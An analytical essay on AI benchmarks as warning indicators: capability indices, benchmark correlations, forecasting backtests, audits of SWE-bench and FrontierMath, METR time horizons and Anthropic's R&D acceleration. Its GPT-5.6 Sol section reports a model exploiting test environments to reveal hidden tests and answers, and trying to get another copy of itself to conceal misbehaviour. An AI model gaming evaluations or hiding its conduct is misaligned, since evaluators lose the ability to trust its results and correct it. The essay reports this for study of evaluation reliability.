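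Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later found a weaker but still dominant common factor in benchmarks created since 2023 (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*). The first component captured about half the variance, and all its listed weights were positive, ranging from 0.19 for very hard mathematics to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch filled in the many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the common factor look somewhat stronger than it is.

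### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

PCA is awkward to use over long periods because few models have taken the same tests. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects the resulting short series. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares its method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and slope s. The expected score is:

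score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The invented example below uses two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 18% |
| 150 | 88% | 38% |
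| 160 | 95% | 62% |

Between 150 and 160, the score rises by 7 points on the easier benchmark and 24 on the harder one, so the harder benchmark is much better for comparing models in that range.

Epoch AI uses a program to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit the actual scores. A benchmark is rated as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Two models can therefore be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models link their results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

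According to Epoch AI, the index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, each with at least four scores. Epoch takes a model's best score across settings and corrects for guessing. If random answers would score 25 percent, a score of 70 percent becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60 percent.

In data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. The highest value was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A later Epoch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives 167 for OpenAI's newer model. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June, correctly forecast a value between 162 and 171 for a new leading model in early September.

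Individual values are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, or nearly six months of progress at the current rate. That interval includes Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, so the index cannot reliably rank these three models.

Differences in testing also affect the scores. When Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the model averaged 55 percent. The developer had reported 65 percent. Epoch thinks the two runs used different settings, but it could not identify the exact cause because benchmark administrators often don't publish their settings.

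Another objection concerns the index's units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on a discussion forum, compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and adds that a tendency to score well on benchmarks can be a distorted measure of actual capability. This seems right. The figure of 14 points a year is useful for judging whether progress on benchmarks has sped up, but it doesn't measure how much more damage a new model could do.

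### Why nearly every benchmark passes the screen

If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with a common factor and share nothing else, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even if one tests mathematics and the other tests knowledge of viruses.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports figures close to this for 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. An analyst should therefore expect an ordinary benchmark with no special connection to the danger to have a correlation of about 0.7 with a test of dangerous skills.

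Some of these correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of model release dates they cover. Epoch AI explains that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. One series in its data runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. The longer series will tend to correlate more strongly with other long series, for the same reason that unrelated series with upward trends do.

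Correlation across models also doesn't measure lead time, because a model's two scores could have been available on the same day. One benchmark provides early warning of another only if models reach the relevant level on it earlier. In the invented example above, models reach 50 percent on the easier benchmark at a capability of 130 and on the harder one at 155. If capability grows by 14 points a year, the lead time is about 1.8 years, whereas at the earlier rate of 6 points a year it would have been more than four. An indicator can therefore lose more than half of its lead time while its correlation with the target stays the same.

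A common factor can even make an indicator of rising risk look like an indicator of improving safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared AI safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capabilities and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. The higher score may mainly reflect greater capability, which could make the model more dangerous.

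### Why the common factor might not last

Whether a general index can warn of a specific danger depends partly on why scores rise together. Epoch's PCA article describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once.

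If the common factor is deep, general capability should be a fairly dependable indicator of dangerous skills, including untested ones. If it is contingent, a developer could train a model heavily for hacking and make it better at hacking than its general score would predict. A developer could also leave biology out of the training, and the model might then know less biology than predicted.

The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found a second component, but it was only borderline significant compared with randomly generated data. It gave positive weight to tasks in which models operate computers and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic has focused on agentic coding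 and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

More recent results contain larger gaps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a coding benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 percent. On a test of controlling a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and Astra 29.8 percent. Compared with the previous version, Fable 5.1, the coding score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 percent, while the robot score more than doubled from 27.6 percent. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. That would support the deep view, but a few results chosen to promote a new model can't settle the question.

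Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not prepared them for, then checking whether the scores follow the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one candidate for such a test, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience. Early results suggested that they struggle to.

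### A backtest of six ways to predict agent performance

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what a forecaster would have had at the time. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on.

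They considered four predictors: training compute, release date, the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. On the Chatbot Arena website, people compare answers from two models and choose the better one, and the rating summarises how often each model wins. When the researchers predicted scores on one benchmark, they left that benchmark out of the principal component so that its scores were not used to predict themselves.

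They first tested each predictor on all the models. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points for the principal component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. Release date was the worst because companies release small, weak models at the same time as large ones.

The second test was closer to a real forecast. Nobody knows the principal component or Elo rating of a model that doesn't exist yet, so each method had to start from compute or release date. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from that input, while others first predicted Elo or the principal component with a straight line and then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. This time the researchers counted errors only for frontier models.

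| Method | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did much better for frontier models, and the best method combined it with the principal component. But for their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the runner-up, which used release date and Elo. Nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, but many lacked some benchmark scores, and companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute. The choice was probably sensible, because with so few frontier models in the test, the difference between the two methods (8.2 versus 9.5) could easily be due to chance.

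"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted benchmark scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, it predicted 87 percent for the best publicly known setup and 54 percent for a simple one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it predicted 66 and 55 percent. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, it predicted 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

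The 87 percent forecast was somewhat too high. The best score developers had reported by January 2026 was about 81 percent, from Claude Opus 4.5. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* lists later Claude scores of 87.6, 88.6 and 93.9 percent, so the record passed 90 percent well within the interval. These are the developer's own figures, and inspections have found faults in many of the benchmark's tasks. The Cybench forecast is harder to check because reported scores depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets.

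An error of six points almost a year ahead is a good result. The method's average error was larger in a backtest, even though some of the backtest's windows were only two months long. Simply repeating the latest score would have been much less accurate, because the best public setup using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62 percent when Pimpale and colleagues wrote the paper. The forecast was too high, which is surprising because they had warned that their forecasts might be too low for leaving out the new reasoning models.

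However, the only information this method uses about a future model is its release date. The method's success is evidence that progress continued at roughly the expected rate. It does not show that any particular benchmark gives early warning of another, and the method would not reveal that one skill was about to improve unusually fast.

### Why 38 models are not 38 independent observations

Thirty of the 38 models in the backtest belong to four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. Three of the thirty are versions of Llama 2 that other developers trained further. Two versions of another model, OpenChat 3.5, differ by at most two percentage points on each of the six benchmarks, so the second adds almost no information to the first.

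A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the effective number of independent observations when models come in families. If n models come in families of m, and the errors of two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). For 40 models in families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 40 / 2.5, or 16. An analyst who treats all 40 as independent will be far too confident in the results.

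Testing on later models only partly solves the problem. If Llama 3 is in the group used for fitting and Llama 3.1 is in the test group, a pattern peculiar to Llama can pass the test. A stricter test leaves whole families, or all the models from one company, out of the fitting group and checks whether the relationship still holds for them. The frontier has even fewer independent cases. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting models behind Epoch's trend for reasoning models.

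### Removing the common factor first

A better screen asks whether a benchmark predicts the target among models with the same general capability. One way to do this is with a partial correlation, which removes the part of the correlation that the common factor accounts for:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²) × (1 − r_yg²))

Here x is the candidate, y is the target and g is general capability. The table shows two invented candidates for predicting a hacking target whose correlation with general capability is 0.8.

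| Candidate | Correlation with target | Correlation with general capability | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning test | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Test of finding flaws in code | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

An ordinary screen would rate the two tests equally, but only the flaw-finding test adds information for someone who already has a general index. The reasoning test is related to the target only through general capability.

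Analysts should leave both the candidate and the target out when calculating general capability, or they will remove part of the relationship under study. Epoch's general index therefore isn't ideal if it includes the candidate. The remaining differences between models are small, so errors like the ten-point disagreement over GPQA Diamond can easily hide them. In Epoch's PCA, every component after the second was consistent with noise. Analysts should probably expect few candidates to pass and should test those that do on later models from other families.

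Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 is better at mathematics than expected from its overall level. The cybersecurity index is the most useful for monitoring risk because it includes many hacking benchmarks that are not in the general index. If it began to rise faster than the general index across several companies' models, that would be a more specific warning than any single score.

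Analysts who remove the common factor from benchmark scores should still track it. If general capability accounts for most of the danger, a rise in the general index remains the main warning. The index works best as the baseline that a specialised benchmark has to improve on, just as a flu forecast has to improve on the previous week's official figure.

### Testing benchmarks against events outside them

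All of these screens use one set of benchmark scores to predict another. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without making them better overall. A score could therefore pass every statistical test and still predict harm poorly.

In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. The tools used models that already scored well on coding benchmarks, but the developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Current models are much more capable, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The trial is still good evidence that higher benchmark scores and practical benefits can come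 at different times, and that users' impressions are an unreliable measure of those benefits.

Benchmarks built from real work narrow this gap. The Remote Labor Index, one of the ECI's inputs, uses the kind of projects that companies pay freelancers to do. But because Epoch uses the benchmark's scores to calculate the ECI, they are not an independent test of it.

Cybersecurity may offer the best outcome data so far. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and described it as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. Disclosures happen outside any benchmark, and people record them continuously. They are an imperfect measure of danger because people who report flaws are usually helping to fix them, and the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. To test a cyber benchmark as a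 leading indicator, analysts could check whether it rose faster than general capability in the months before the spike. That would cover only one event, so they would need to set the prediction rule now and see whether it also worked for the next one.

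## SWE-bench, FrontierMath and METR's time horizon: what inspection changed

A benchmark score measures how often a model passed an automatic check. To find out why it passed or failed, someone has to read the tasks and the transcripts of the model's attempts. In 2026 several organisations did this for widely used indicators of AI progress, and their findings changed how much the scores could be trusted.

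### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a programmer dealt with it. The model's new code must pass hidden tests that the old code fails, without breaking anything that worked before.

SWE-bench Verified was itself a product of expert review. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to a problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company checked them again because the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

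OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the problems and selected the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5 percent of the problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the code. For example, one test fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

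The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, which a model had failed. Faulty tests make models fail, so these problems should have a higher error rate than the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was badly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. Models tend to pass problems with such tests, so most of those problems would be among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

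If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above about 84 percent, which would explain why progress seemed to slow near 81 percent. Yet later Claude models scored up to 93.9 percent, which requires passing at least 51 of the 82. Some of these problems may have been easier to pass than the engineers thought, but OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers.

The first signs came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of these problems required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the problem description. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

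OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. This is good evidence that they had been trained on those problems, which is unsurprising because the projects are public and companies train on public code. But OpenAI did not report what share of the problems each model had been trained on, so nobody can correct the scores for it.

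Bad tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, while memorization raises them. Someone who used the benchmark as a leading indicator might have seen a slowdown caused by bad tests, followed by a recovery caused partly by memorization.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, added SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard to monitor capabilities, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In eight months, the share of tasks that the best models passed rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent.

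In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to check the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

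This is a better estimate for the whole benchmark than the first audit could give, because the filter was not limited to failed tasks. It may still be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The engineers had to judge each task themselves before they saw the filter's analysis, a precaution like the one Gennatas and colleagues took with clinicians. They were better than the agents at noticing tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

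The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Reviewers can usually detect this copying by reading a transcript, but not from the score alone.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. Most of the problems are secret, so models are much less likely to have trained on the answers.

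In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The new set addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, including 43 percent of those in the easier tiers and 38 percent of those in Tier 4. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

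The 42 percent is a share of the whole set, unlike the 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified. That is remarkably high for problems that experts had both written and checked. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist a day to solve, and keeping the problems secret reduces that number further. Secrecy therefore makes errors in the problems harder to find, even though it protects the benchmark from another kind of error.

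The AI review probably could not have worked a few years earlier, when models were too weak to find a mathematician's mistakes. It might still miss an error if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, because the model's answer would then match the wrong answer on file.

According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a marketing agency, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. If so, a screen based on rank correlations would have shown little wrong with the old version. The errors would have mattered more to someone tracking when models reach a given score, such as 50 percent, because incorrect reference answers delay that date. In Google Flu Trends, too, high correlations hid errors in the estimated levels.

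### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR's time horizon instead measures ability in human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

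METR collects software tasks of many lengths, with a human time for each, and runs the model on them several times. It then fits a logistic curve, which has an S shape, to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is why h is called the 50 percent horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar formula, but with a difficulty estimated from the models' scores instead of human time. Because the formula uses logarithms, increasing the task length from one hour to two has the same effect as increasing it from ten to twenty.

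For an invented model with a horizon of four hours and β of 0.8, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 83% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of about 1.2 hours, a more useful figure for someone who needs reliable work.

The estimate depends mainly on tasks near the horizon, because short tasks that a model nearly always completes provide little information about its limits. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026 take people eight hours or more, and those 31 largely determine a leading model's horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and considered this the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

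### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or over 270 hours

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

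METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how a few tasks can make such a difference. Suppose β is 0.8 and the only informative tasks are ten that take people 16 hours each. A model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 3 of 10 and the curve gives a horizon of 7.7 hours. If METR discarded the four cheating attempts, the model would have 3 of 6 and a horizon of 16 hours. If cheating counted as success, it would have 7 of 10 and a horizon of 33 hours.

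Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding an exploit is a real skill and is relevant to hacking. Discarding the attempts would overestimate the model if it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

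METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR had earlier given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range was also wide, but it lay entirely within the task lengths METR could test.

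It is uncertain whether less detected cheating means a model is safer to use. METR thought it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly, because people noticed. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide it. Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a lower rate may only reflect a different prompt.

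Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to time horizons for a different reason. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. He thinks data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons. He also finds that at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These are serious objections to treating 11 hours on METR's tasks as 11 hours of ordinary work, but weaker objections to using the horizon to compare models. Naam also had little data from Anthropic.

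### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the more general claim that a measure loses its value as a measure when people pursue it as a goal.

Suppose a score is the sum of real skill and tricks that work only on the test, and that one version of a model has 60 points of skill and 5 of tricks, while another has 55 and 15. A company that wants the highest score will choose the second version, which scores 70 instead of 65 but is less skilful. When nobody was choosing by score, differences in tricks were small and the score followed skill fairly well. Choosing by score weakens that connection, even if everyone involved is honest.

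The law fits Sol's exploits and the copied solutions on SWE-bench Pro. Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes tests, which can reward any method of passing. The law applies less clearly to SWE-bench Verified, since a company can train on public code without meaning to raise its benchmark score. It doesn't apply to the errors in FrontierMath, which were ordinary mistakes by the people who made it. Correcting the answers fixes those errors for good, whereas new tests will be open to new exploits.

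A monitor can reduce the pressure by keeping some tasks private and not rewarding anyone for the result. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. Inspectors would still have to read transcripts, because a model can look for an exploit in a test it has never seen.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published an indicator based on such evidence, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic reviews Slack messages and other internal records and rates its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning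 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. None of the work was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

At that time the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. If that work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, the company would finish its research only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads unimportant tasks.

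That month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam gave a sceptical reading of AI-assisted research. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI. But for the process to sustain itself, he argued, each improvement would have to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. He estimated that the effect would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do this. On this view, AI could lead far more of the work without causing runaway progress. Naam admitted that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

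In November, a METR team that had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

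METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's central estimate therefore falls slightly short of a doubling caused by AI, but is much closer to one than Anthropic's September finding suggested.

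The estimate also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the lower figure of 1.4, METR suggested that the index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The second explanation would mean that Goodhart's law affects the measure of acceleration itself.

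Part of the acceleration was visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. METR's data included three of these, which finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. This supports the earlier worry that published scores may lag behind the research they are supposed to track.

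Whether the share of work led by Claude gave any warning is less clear. METR measured faster progress from October 2025, but the share was still below 1 percent four months later. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's interviewees also said that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant. If so, an index of work that AI leads may start to rise only after the speed-up has begun. A single case can't settle this, but it is a reason to also watch the share at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

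Other internal measures suggested much bigger effects. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

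Anthropic had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic's reading of the November findings was close to METR's. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and promised a separate report from the company. The main disagreement with Naam is therefore about what happens next. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the following 12 months, but said it was not confident about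 this.

### The reviewers' own interests

Most of the people who inspected these indicators had a stake in the result.

| Indicator | Reviewer | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Created the benchmark and competes with other companies on it |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | Had recommended the benchmark and competes on it |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Runs the benchmark, which OpenAI funded |
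| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Created the measure and needed OpenAI's approval to publish |
| Pace of Anthropic's research | METR | Depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could redact the report |

Some of these interests conflict. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified when a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had the highest reported score, which might arouse suspicion. But the audit also exposed faults in OpenAI's own work, and five months later the company admitted that its recommended replacement was faulty too. These admissions are more credible than a favourable review would have been. Outsiders can also look up the public problems OpenAI cites and see that the tests are unfair.

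They can't do that for most of FrontierMath. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so it may be able to study problems that its competitors never see. This is a reason to treat its scores more cautiously than those of other companies, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

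The restrictions had a greater effect at Anthropic. METR took no payment from the company, apart from free use of its models for the work, and had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of how much of the acceleration AI caused.

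Reviewers' interests also affect which indicators get audited. OpenAI first re-examined SWE-bench Verified because scores had almost stopped rising, which is frustrating for a company trying to show progress. A developer has much less reason to look for a fault that lets scores rise at the expected rate.

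## Cremer and Whittlestone's "canaries": milestones chosen from expert causal maps

Even if inspectors find that a benchmark's scores are trustworthy, those scores may have little to do with the event people want warning of. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed starting with the event and asking experts what AI would have to be able to do before it could happen. They called the most important of these milestones "canaries", after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air.

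Cremer and Whittlestone took the idea from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had suggested some canaries in 2020. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists them as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a systematic procedure for choosing canaries.

### The three steps

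Experts first list milestones on the way to a chosen event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking people questions outside their expertise. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but they know where their methods fail. Psychologists may know which human abilities machines lack. The organisers can turn each of these limitations into a milestone, then survey a larger group to see which milestones are widely accepted.

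Next, the experts draw a causal map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one map together and vote on the arrows they disagree about.

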